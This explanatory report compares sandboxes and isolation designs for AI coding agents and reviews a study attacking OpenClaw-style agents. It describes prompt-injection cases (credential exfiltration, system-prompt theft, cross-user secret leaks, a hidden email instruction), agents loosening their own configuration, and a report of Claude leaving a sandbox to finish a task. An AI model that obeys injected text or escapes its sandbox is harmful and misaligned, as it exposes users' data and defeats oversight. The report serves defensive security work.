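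Claude Code removes the command's direct network connection and provides a proxy outside the sandbox instead. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace with no route out, while on macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks each hostname against a list of allowed hosts, and the developer adds registry.npmjs.org and api.github.com to that list. The agent can do anything an allowed service lets it do, so Anthropic now treats each entry as giving the agent new capabilities.

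In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary set-up steps, an instruction to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network destinations would have stopped Claude from sending the credentials.

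The build still has two real tokens, which a malicious package could read. A credential proxy keeps them outside the sandbox:

1. Claude Code puts a random placeholder in GH_TOKEN for the session.
2. The build sends a request to api.github.com with the placeholder in it.
3. The proxy checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
4. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request, and the build never sees the token.

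The developer should tie each token to its own host. In Anthropic's sample settings, GH_TOKEN works only with api.github.com, but NPM_TOKEN has no such restriction, so the proxy would insert it into requests to any allowed host. The agent can still use a hidden token for anything the token permits, so a token that can only read one repository is safer than one that can change every repository the developer owns.

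To replace the placeholder, the proxy has to decrypt the request, which Claude Code supports only as an experimental setting. AWS requests carry a signature computed from their contents, so the proxy also has to sign them again. It can't re-sign streaming uploads, so they fail. Claude Code can also hide a token stored in a file, but on macOS it blocks the whole file instead, so tools that log in with that file stop working.

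Other companies have built similar proxies. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes one for agents in Cloudflare's cloud, and Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes one from AWS. Strands Box also records what an agent has done, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data. AWS's Marc Brooker acknowledges that this requires users to trust more code, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the rules.

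Codex's cloud version does not give the agent the tokens. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it first installs the dependencies in a set-up phase that has network access and secrets. It then removes the secrets and, by default, starts the agent offline. This would suit the example build if the set-up phase also fetched the shared file, but adding a package later would require network access again.

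### Codex, Claude Code and Zed compared

| | Codex | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | On | Off | On since version 1.14 |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary directories | Project and a temporary directory | Project |
| Protected parts of the project | .git, .codex and .agents | Git hooks and settings, agent settings, editor settings, shell start-up files | .git |
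| Network | Off | Asks about each new host | Off until the user allows it |
| Outside the sandbox | MCP servers, app connectors, browser control | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | File editing tool, MCP and language servers, external agents |
| Native Windows | Own sandbox | None | None |

Codex has the safest defaults of the three because its sandbox is on from the start. The sandbox can also run natively on Windows. But if a user turns on network access without listing permitted hosts, Codex's commands can reach the whole network. OpenAI says it uses a stricter policy internally, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

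Claude Code is less strict than Codex about keeping commands in a sandbox. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. It may also offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but if an earlier rule allows that command, the rerun needs no further approval. Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits. Administrators who rely on Claude Code's sandbox for security should configure it to be similarly strict.

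### NVIDIA's controls and the configuration files

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations.
- Block writes outside the project directory.
- Block writes to configuration files, including those inside the project.

Network limits make it harder to steal data or control the machine remotely. Limits on writes protect files that other programs run automatically, such as shell start-up scripts.

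Configuration files inside the project need separate protection because they can contain commands as well as preferences. They can define hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, and specify how to start MCP servers. Agent programs often run both outside the sandbox. Project settings may also list which commands the agent can run, so an agent that edits them could loosen its own restrictions. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md can influence later sessions, and a harmful change saved to a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

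NVIDIA therefore says that users should change these files by hand and that an approval prompt should not be able to authorise the agent to change them. Claude Code follows this advice for sandboxed commands on its list of protected files. The only exception is when the user turns off file isolation altogether. Zed doesn't let its agent request write access to .git. Codex, however, lets a user's own profile make its protected settings directory writable.

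Protection has to start before the agent program opens the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for that consent before acting on the project's settings. Even if the configuration files are protected, trusted programs on the host may act on other files that a sandboxed agent wrote.

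NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the project, hiding credentials, sandboxing the whole code editor and giving the sandbox its own kernel. It recommends that users approve each exception separately. Claude Code's option to allow a host and not ask again is more convenient but doesn't meet that recommendation.

### Windows

Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI considered and rejected three built-in mechanisms. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may start almost any development tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine without the developer's files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. To use integrity levels, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low-trust, which would have let other low-trust programs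 write to it too.

OpenAI's first design needed no administrator rights. It created a special identity and ran commands under a restricted token, so Windows allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission. This worked for files, but to block network access the design relied mostly on settings that directed programs to a nonexistent proxy. A program could ignore those settings and connect directly.

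Codex's current design runs commands under one of two new Windows accounts. Firewall rules block network access for one account but not the other. An administrator has to approve the setup, which creates the accounts and rules. Codex must also give the accounts permission to read the developer's files, which can be slow, so it does part of this in the background.

Companies may forbid new accounts or firewall changes on their computers. According to OpenAI's *Windows*, Codex can then fall back to the first design, with its weaker network limits. Claude Code, Cursor and Zed avoid the problem by using their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, which runs Linux on a Windows machine. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced an early preview of Execution Containers, which let developers state an agent's limits and have Windows enforce them. If the feature matures, other agents may not need their own version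 of OpenAI's workaround.

### What stops working

Package installation fails if a package manager needs a host or directory that the developer hasn't allowed. Allowing it usually fixes this, but not for programs that ignore the proxy. Most database drivers and plain ssh try to connect directly, so Claude Code's sandbox blocks them even when their destination is allowed. On macOS, Git can't use SSH inside the sandbox, and Seatbelt may prevent command-line tools such as gh and terraform from verifying a server's certificate.

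The sandbox also interferes with local services. On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private localhost, the address a machine uses to reach itself, so a test can't connect to a database that the developer started outside the sandbox. On macOS, a setting allows such connections, but it also opens access to every other local service. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and the testing tool Jest works only without Watchman, a program that monitors files for changes.

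Editor extensions are often built to run with full access, and the developers of these agents have mostly left them outside the sandbox. Anthropic tried running local MCP servers inside a virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Updates to the virtual machine broke some of the servers' dependencies, and servers that needed to connect to local databases couldn't run there, so Anthropic moved local MCP servers back to the host. Developers can put Claude Code's extensions behind the same boundary as its commands by running the whole program in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

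Claude Code also lets users exclude particular commands from the sandbox. An excluded command runs with the user's full permissions, so it is safer to let the sandbox access one more directory or host if that is all the command needs.

Setting up the sandbox can fail. Ubuntu 24.04 blocks a kernel feature that Bubblewrap needs, so OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells users to install an extra security profile. An administrator can instead turn off the restriction for the whole machine, but that weakens protection for everything else on it.

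### Interruptions, failed tasks and delays

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, and in February 2026 about a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox. Both companies measured their own products and counted different things, so the figures don't show whose sandbox works better. They are good evidence that sandboxes save users time, but they don't measure how many attacks the sandboxes block.

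In Cursor's internal tests, sandboxed agents initially did worse on some tasks and kept retrying blocked commands without asking for the permission they needed. Cursor's developers changed the error messages to name the restriction that blocked the command and sometimes suggest requesting more access. Haugland reports that test results then improved significantly, but gives no figures. Developers who add a sandbox should therefore expect to change the agent's instructions and error messages too.

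Virtual machines add more delay than process sandboxes. A microVM such as Firecracker starts quickly, but it runs a small Linux system rather than a developer's Mac with all its tools. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, so any start-up failure left the user with no working agent. It then moved the agent's loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security monitoring software.

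Users can also put a separate sandbox around an agent without waiting for its developers. Willison (2026) released three prototypes in *External sandboxes for coding agents*. Each runs every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi, another agent, in a Linux sandbox that can access only chosen folders and hosts. One uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's containers and the third uses the QEMU virtual machine. All three use the same protocols, so a user can switch sandboxes without rewriting the agent.

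### Agents on Kubernetes

Companies that run many agents on servers have less reason to preserve a developer's laptop environment, so they can use stronger isolation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a design built on Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running model-generated code. Each session gets a new sandbox that uses either gVisor or Kata Containers. Kata runs each workload in a small virtual machine.

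Kubernetes can give a program a token for controlling the cluster. In Narasimha's design, the sandbox receives no such token and usually has no internet access. The agent can contact only the cluster's DNS service, one model provider and a gateway that checks its requests. The network rules must identify outside services by hostname because their IP addresses change. Tools behind the gateway hold the credentials needed to change the cluster.

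Starting a new sandbox for every session adds delay, so Agent Sandbox can keep a pool ready. Narasimha reports no measurements of the design's speed or security. The design assumes that the agent can work through a gateway, which is easier to arrange for a new service than for a coding agent built to use a full computer.

### Does a light sandbox suffice?

The main argument for process sandboxes is that agents make mistakes and sometimes do more than they were asked, but aren't trying to attack their users. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. A light sandbox can stop an unrequested action from damaging files outside the project. OpenAI says the sandbox limits what commands can access, while training helps the model use that access as the user intends.

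Prompt injection can make even a well-behaved agent act for an attacker. Anthropic reported that in one test of Claude Opus 4.7, attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Narasimha therefore designs the whole system as if the attacker already controls the agent. Likewise, Zed considers rules that check command text useful for a well-aligned agent but not against an attacker.

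The reply is right about the threat, but a light sandbox can still help because the operating system enforces the same limits no matter who influenced the command. The broad default permissions are a more immediate weakness. If commands can read almost every file, an attacker may need only one permitted network destination to steal data. Developers who turn on network access should also restrict reads and hide credentials.

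Sharing a kernel becomes riskier as models get better at finding flaws. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in container sandboxes. Anthropic has also seen Claude leave a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. A process sandbox is probably enough for a developer working on familiar code with the network off. An agent that works unattended on code from strangers should have a separate kernel, although a separate kernel still can't separate the user's instructions from hostile text in the model's context.

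## Does wrapping an agent protect it as well as rebuilding it?

Codex and Claude Code sandbox the commands an agent runs but leave much of the agent program outside the sandbox. Developers can instead wrap the whole agent, or write a new one with protections built in. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in May on OpenClaw and three similar agents. The wrapper protected the host machine nearly as well as the rewrites did. It didn't isolate the agent's users from one another at all, and neither rewrite did so reliably.

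### The four agents

OpenClaw runs on its user's machine and can work with files, email, calendars and other accounts. Users extend it with skills, which are written instructions for a task, sometimes bundled with programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Pirch and colleagues cite a list of more than 100 CVEs, five of them critical, from OpenClaw's first five months.

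NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, runs OpenClaw unchanged inside a container. The agent's configuration is part of the container image, so the agent can't loosen its own limits. A separate gateway filters network connections and keeps credentials out of the agent's reach.

IronClaw, from the company NEAR AI, is a rewrite of OpenClaw that puts security first. Its core is in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and it runs many of its tools in a WebAssembly sandbox. It has fewer features than OpenClaw.

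Nanobot is also a rewrite, but its developers aimed to keep the code small. Its main loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of Python, which makes it easier to review.

### The agent as an operating system

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the language model as an untrusted user and the agent runtime as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs, and the model's context to memory. The runtime should therefore enforce its limits even when an attacker controls the model, just as a kernel enforces its limits no matter what a user tries.

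Agents lack some of the protections that the comparison with operating systems assumes. A kernel has more privilege than the programs it limits, but in many OpenClaw-style agents, the code that handles input has the same privilege as the code that runs tools and opens files. None of the four agents gives each tool its own context, so one tool's output can influence the next tool call. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) similarly found that skills and plug-ins get the agent's full privileges when they load, and that memory files have no access control.

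### How the researchers ran the attacks

The attackers in the study could message the agent or supply something it used, such as a skill, a file or a website. They knew the agent's source code and default settings but had no direct access to the host. The researchers assumed that an attacker could make the model produce any output. They left out attacks on the agents' web management pages and on pairing, the step that approves a new contact.

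Each agent ran in its own virtual machine. Before every test, the researchers restored the machine from a clean snapshot so one attack couldn't affect the next. They detected the attacks' effects with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. If an attack was supposed to change a protected file, the monitor recorded the write even if the agent later undid it. It also tracked programs the agent started, including those in Docker containers.

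All four agents used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, in the main tests. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. This can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. An attack with a 10% chance of working on each trial would have a 27% chance of counting as a success, so some of the attacks that failed might work for an attacker who tried more times.

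### What the attacks achieved

The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
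| Limits on web access and messages | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 |

In the sandbox tests, an attacker asked the agent to rewrite its own code, reveal its system prompt, print secrets from its environment, fetch a secret from the home directory and change its settings. Nanobot blocked all five requests, NemoClaw blocked all but the one for the system prompt, and IronClaw blocked all but the one to change settings.

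NemoClaw was the only agent that stopped an attacker from fetching an arbitrary web page. IronClaw has a list of allowed addresses for its tools, but the attack still worked. Pirch and colleagues point out that a filter has to cover every route, because an attacker can use any route it misses. Covering every route is easier with an outer boundary, since all of the agent's traffic has to cross it.

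All four agents revealed one user's secret to another user, and all four sent an unsolicited message to a third person when an attacker asked them to.

### Why NemoClaw can't tell two users apart

Suppose Alice and Bob share an assistant inside NemoClaw. Alice tells it the door code for her office, and OpenClaw saves the conversation. When Bob asks for the code, OpenClaw opens the saved conversation and sends him the code through Telegram.

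None of these steps breaks a rule that NemoClaw enforces. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026) explains that the agent runs under a single account and can write to a few directories. Bob's request reaches the kernel as a program opening its own file, and the reply reaches the network filter as a connection to Telegram, which the assistant needs in order to work. OpenClaw holds the information about who owns each conversation, so a check would have to happen there.

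Skills and memory raise the same problem. In one test, a skill's script overwrote MEMORY.md, the file that holds the agent's long-term notes. OpenClaw also has to write to this file, so making it read-only would stop the agent from saving new notes. In another, one skill saved a secret to a file, and a different skill running under the same account read it.

NemoClaw could separate Alice from Bob if each had their own copy, because Bob's assistant would then have no file containing Alice's code. But all of Alice's skills would still share one copy with her assistant's memory, so separate copies would not stop a malicious skill from changing the assistant's notes.

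### What OpenClaw's developers promise

OpenClaw's developers don't count many of these results as vulnerabilities, since they expect people who share a gateway to trust each other. According to OpenClaw's documentation, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use those tools. The gateway uses each conversation's identifier to route messages, not to control who can read them. Operators can limit which conversations an agent can reach and give teammates different roles, but the developers describe these roles as guardrails for people working together, not as isolation.

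They also reject reports that consist only of prompt injection, unless the attack gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They say most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

In 11 of the 16 tests, the attacker was a person who was allowed to message the agent. For OpenClaw, these tests cover a use that its developers tell operators to avoid. The results still matter to a careful operator, because a trusted colleague could forward a document with hidden instructions to rewrite the agent's code, and a model that followed them would do the same damage. But the study gave most of its instructions directly in messages, so it doesn't show how often hidden instructions would succeed.

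### How far the totals can be compared

The totals seem to rank Nanobot first, then IronClaw, then NemoClaw. However, they cover different sets of attacks. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw because it lacked the necessary features, and one of those didn't apply to Nanobot either. On the 12 attacks that applied to all four agents, the result changes:

| Agent | Successful attacks out of the same 12 |
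|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 12 |
| NemoClaw | 7 |
| IronClaw | 7 |
| Nanobot | 4 |

NemoClaw, the wrapper, tied with IronClaw, the security-focused rewrite, but they failed different tests. IronClaw stopped the theft of the system prompt and an attack that hid a command in a file, both of which worked on NemoClaw. NemoClaw stopped a settings change and an arbitrary web request, both of which worked on IronClaw.

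All four attacks that didn't apply to IronClaw came through skills, and all four worked on NemoClaw. Leaving out a risky feature protects users, but an OpenClaw user could get much of the same protection by not installing skills from strangers.

Nanobot's lead also depends partly on its settings. Pirch and colleagues turned on its sandbox, which is off by default, because the project's instructions recommend it, but they left OpenClaw's optional sandbox off. They defend using recommended defaults because an ordinary user can't be expected to understand every security setting. The comparison is a fair test of what users get, but it poorly measures what OpenClaw could do with careful configuration. NemoClaw was also at a very early stage, and the researchers had to fix a set-up bug in version 0.0.19 before they could test it.

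The totals also count every attack equally. An attacker who rewrites the agent's code could take over the host, which is usually worse than learning the names of the agent's other contacts. NemoClaw blocked the code change and the theft of stored credentials, so its total understates its value to someone who mainly wants to protect a laptop. For a company whose employees share one assistant, the five failures to separate users, skills and memory matter more.

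The choice of model made a large difference for OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, while 6 of 12 still worked on IronClaw. The model was refusing requests that OpenClaw's runtime would have carried out, so this result doesn't mean that OpenClaw has stronger boundaries. The researchers didn't adapt their prompts to get around these refusals, partly to save money. On IronClaw, a simple prompt injection overcame a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A better model makes these attacks harder, but an operator can't rely on it to refuse every version of a request.

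### What has changed since the study

All three of the larger projects have released new versions, so the results from May may no longer describe them.

NemoClaw is still in early preview. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for version 0.0.138 describe stricter checks during installation and a longer list of credential files to keep out of container images. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) reported in October that the wrapper also supports two other agent frameworks, Hermes Agent and LangChain Deep Agents. In November, NVIDIA announced that it was giving OpenShell, the software that enforces NemoClaw's limits, to the non-profit Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Barkley (2026) says in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell. These changes make the wrapper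 available for more agents, but they don't separate users who share one copy.

OpenClaw's developers have been changing its internals. They fixed one relevant flaw soon after 2026.4.15, the version in the study. According to CraftedSignal, a vulnerability feed, the flaw let a manipulated model write unsafe settings in versions before 2026.4.23.

OpenClaw introduced fs-safe, a library that helps plug-ins avoid accidentally writing outside their own directories, in a security roadmap from May. Its developers say it isn't a sandbox, because a plug-in that can run shell commands can bypass it. Proxyline sends OpenClaw's network traffic through a proxy that the operator controls, but some kinds of connection can bypass it, including those from separate programs that OpenClaw starts. Command approvals now also check nested commands, so a forbidden deletion is caught even inside a shell call.

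OpenClaw 2.0 followed in August. It stores conversations in a database and lets several people share a cloud session, according to Pogorelec's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). A database gives developers a clearer place to record who owns each conversation, but by itself it doesn't stop the gateway from showing one user's conversation to another. The release also added a sandbox for untrusted code, but the sandbox is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

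An audit of OpenClaw by the security company Trail of Bits shows why such internal changes are difficult. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical. In some, a request lost its permission limits as it passed through several steps. In others, OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another. The developers have fixed the flaws that needed action, but any new feature that passes work between agents can introduce the same kind of mistake.

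OpenClaw's developers have chosen wrapping for customers who don't trust each other. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental "fleet" command that gives each tenant a complete gateway in its own container, with separate credentials, files and messaging accounts. *From Laptop to Organization* describes how a team at the United Nations University took a similar approach without changing OpenClaw's code. The team gave each user a separate workspace in a hardened container and added a sign-in system outside.

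**IronClaw** has changed the most. NEAR AI announced separate workspaces for users in its March release notes, *ironclaw-v0.22.0* (2026), and "complete multi-tenant isolation" two days later in *ironclaw-v0.23.0* (2026). Pirch and colleagues tested version 0.24.0 and could still read and change another user's data. They used the default settings apart from one search feature, so the new isolation may not have been active. Either way, users who relied on the announcement and kept the defaults would not have been protected.

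In July, NEAR AI released IronClaw 1.0, which it had rebuilt again. *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026) says that every action now passes through one component, called the guard, which can ask for approval before sensitive actions. The rebuilt agent now also has a wrapper around each user's commands. A month after the 1.0 release, *ironclaw-v1.4.0* (2026) announced a persistent container for each user in one local configuration, and a network proxy for each user that keeps credentials away from sandboxed code.

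### The case for wrapping

Wrapping lets users keep OpenClaw's features and its developers' security fixes. In February 2026, researchers reported that a malicious website could take control of an OpenClaw gateway on a visitor's laptop by guessing its password. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), OpenClaw's developers released a fix in less than 24 hours. A wrapper's users can get such a fix as soon as the wrapper's maintainers move to the new version of OpenClaw. A rewrite avoids some of OpenClaw's bugs, but its own developers have to find and fix any bugs it does have.

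The wrapper also keeps its controls outside the program it limits. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) describes another flaw, which let attackers use OpenClaw's own control interface to turn off approvals and move commands out of their container. NemoClaw locks its file limits when it creates the sandbox, so an attacker who took over OpenClaw couldn't remove them this way, but would still control everything inside the sandbox.

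NVIDIA says OpenShell can run OpenClaw, Claude Code or Codex without changes to their code. A team can therefore maintain one boundary for several agents instead of rebuilding each agent.

### The case for rebuilding

A rebuilt runtime can check permissions where it opens the data. When Bob asks for Alice's door code, the runtime can compare the owner of the conversation with the person asking, and refuse if they differ. It can also limit which files each skill can access, or stop a skill from writing to memory. NEAR AI argues that such protections must be part of the architecture so that a new tool or messaging channel gets them automatically.

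Sending every action through one checkpoint doesn't seem to have made the new IronClaw less capable. With the same language model in each agent, it scored 93.5% on PinchBench, a set of 147 everyday tasks, about four points above the next best agent. It also made roughly 15% fewer errors than OpenClaw on OfficeQA, a test of answering questions about long documents. These results weaken the objection that such a checkpoint must make an agent less useful, but the benchmarks don't measure resistance to attack.

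Moving to the new system was harder, since existing users couldn't upgrade directly to version 1.0 when it came out. According to NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0-rc.1*, the preceding test release had no equivalent for several old commands, including those for importing data and managing memory. A new design also doesn't guarantee separation between users. The earlier IronClaw failed all three of the user-separation tests that applied to it.

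For one person, or a small team that shares everything, wrapping OpenClaw is the better choice because it protects the host with little effort and users don't need to be separated. An operator whose customers are strangers can give each of them a wrapped copy. Rebuilding becomes worthwhile when people need to share part of an agent, for example when a company wants its employees to use the same skills but keep their conversations private. Separate copies make this awkward, because every shared skill or document has to be copied to each one or provided through another service that needs its own access control.

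## Can privileges be separated inside an agent?

An agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers and send messages for its user, so an outer sandbox must allow both. The sandbox can't detect whether the user or a hostile email led the agent to send a message. Several research designs therefore put a boundary inside the agent, between the text it reads and the actions it takes. In a standard test, the most thorough designs stopped every attack they were meant to stop, but developers have to rebuild much of the agent to use them, and the agent then completes fewer tasks. A lighter design called Progent works with existing agents but doesn't track where data came from.

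Suppose Priya emails her colleague Dana to ask for budget.xlsx. The email also quotes a supplier's message with a hidden instruction for any AI agent to send salaries.xlsx to the supplier. Dana tells her agent, "Send priya@example.com the file she asked for in her last email." In an ordinary agent, Dana's instruction and the hidden one enter the same context, and the agent can send any of Dana's files to anyone.

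### Why the model can't do the separating

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and the website pastes it into its own query. Programmers fixed this by sending the query's structure separately from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because SQL has a formal grammar. Ordinary language has none, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites experiments in which neither prompting nor further training reliably taught models to separate instructions from data.

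It also cites a study of twelve published defences that worked on the model or its input, for example by trying to detect hostile text. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but attackers who adapted to them got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The designs below assume that hostile text will sometimes influence a model, and they limit the consequences.

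### A separate context for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), an early design, gives each third-party app its own language model instance, memory and operating-system process. A central program called the hub connects the apps, receives the user's request and chooses an app. If the email app needs a file from the cloud-drive app, it has to send the hub a request in a format that the drive app has declared. The hub asks the user for permission before passing the request on. Ordinary code handles these messages, so hostile text can't change where they go.

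In one of the researchers' examples, a user compares fares from two ride-sharing apps, and one app's description contains an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fare. The attack worked when both apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT because the instruction never reached the model instance that handled the rival app.

In a test of 1,598 attacks using GPT-4, 20.2% succeeded without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a permission request to the user, and the hub attached a warning every time. The test didn't measure how often real users would heed the warning.

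In a separate test, IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three quarters of the queries. That figure understates the slowdown, because 42 of the 103 queries used no app. Queries that used several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. These times exclude the time a person would need to read permission requests, because the test approved them automatically.

The hub compares an app's request with its own plan to determine whether to warn the user. Dana's task needs both email and the cloud drive, so a file request from the email app would match the plan. If the hidden text had changed which file the app requested, the hub might not warn her, and she would have to notice the wrong name herself. Attacks that stay within one app are outside IsolateGPT's scope, although the user still has to approve irreversible actions such as sending an email.

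### Dana's email in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One plans the agent's actions but never reads untrusted data. The other reads the data but has no tools. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the planning model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. For Dana's request, the plan might look like this:

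```
email = get_last_email(sender="priya@example.com")
name  = ask_reader("Which file does she want?", email)
file  = get_file(name)
send_email(to="priya@example.com", attachment=file)
```

The agent then works through the task as follows:

1. The planning model writes all four lines from Dana's request, before anything has opened the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
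3. The reading model looks for the file name. The hidden text may make it answer "salaries.xlsx" instead of "budget.xlsx", but it can't add a line to the plan or change the address.
4. The interpreter fetches the named file and tags it in the same way.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the tool call and its tags to a policy, a short Python function that allows or refuses the call.

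Suppose the policy allows sending a file only to people who already have access to it, and Priya has access to the budget but not the salaries. The interpreter sends budget.xlsx and blocks salaries.xlsx. The supplier receives neither file, because the address came from Dana.

If Dana had instead asked the agent to use an address given in the email, the hidden text could have changed the address too. A policy could then require the user to supply every recipient. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL blocking this kind of attack, which alters a recipient or a file name.

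The policy may also block what Dana wants. Priya may be asking for the budget because she doesn't have access to it, and then the agent has to ask Dana to approve an exception. A looser policy would avoid the interruption but might let the agent send Priya the salaries. Even the strict policy doesn't stop the hidden text from making the agent send Priya a different file that she is allowed to read.

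CaMeL also leaks some information through the agent's behaviour. Suppose a plan opens a public web page only if a private file contains a certain word. The page's owner can learn something about the file from the visit, even though the agent never sends any of the file's text. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in the system.

CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so it may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the code into a map of all the possible steps and uses a model checker, a program that searches such maps for rule violations. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT sends the planning model a description of the steps that lead to it, and the model can try again. In Dana's case, CaMeLoT could reject a plan that takes the recipient's address from the email. It couldn't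 check whether Priya may read the file, because the file is unknown until the reading model has answered. It also assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it can reject safe plans.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, but labels everything the agent handles. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

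{Alice, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Carol}

With these labels, an ordinary agent's whole context becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads one untrusted email. A policy that allows important actions only from a trusted context will then block the rest of the task.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. When a tool returns an email, the planning model receives the trusted fields and a placeholder for each untrusted one. It can pass a placeholder to another tool without receiving the text. If it needs a fact from the text, it can query an isolated model, and FIDES replaces the answer with another placeholder. Dana's agent could therefore find and send the file without showing Priya's email to the planning model.

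Confidentiality labels could also help users who share an agent. Alice's door code from the earlier example could carry a label naming her as its only reader. The label would stay with the code when the agent saved it to memory, and the runtime could refuse to give the code to Bob. However, FIDES normally checks policies only before tool calls, so a shared assistant would also have to check its replies. Costa and colleagues didn't test this. Giving each user a separate context and memory would be simpler, but it would make sharing harder, as separate copies of the agent would.

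### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that leaves the agent's context alone and checks only its tool calls. A language model reads the user's request and drafts a list of allowed calls before the agent has read any outside data. For Dana, the list might allow the agent to read Priya's emails, open files and send email to priya@example.com. Progent blocks any call that isn't on the list, so the agent can't email the supplier.

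Some tasks need permissions that nobody could predict from the request. After a tool returns a result, the language model can therefore propose new rules. If P is the old policy, P′ the new one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update to the policy needs approval if the new policy allows anything that the old one didn't. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether it does, so hostile text can't influence the decision. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

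Progent's rules cover a tool's name and the values the agent gives it, but not where those values came from. If Dana's rules allow any attachment, the agent can send Priya the salaries. After reading the email, the language model might also propose allowing only salaries.xlsx. Progent would accept this change automatically because it removes permissions, which could make the mistake permanent for the task.

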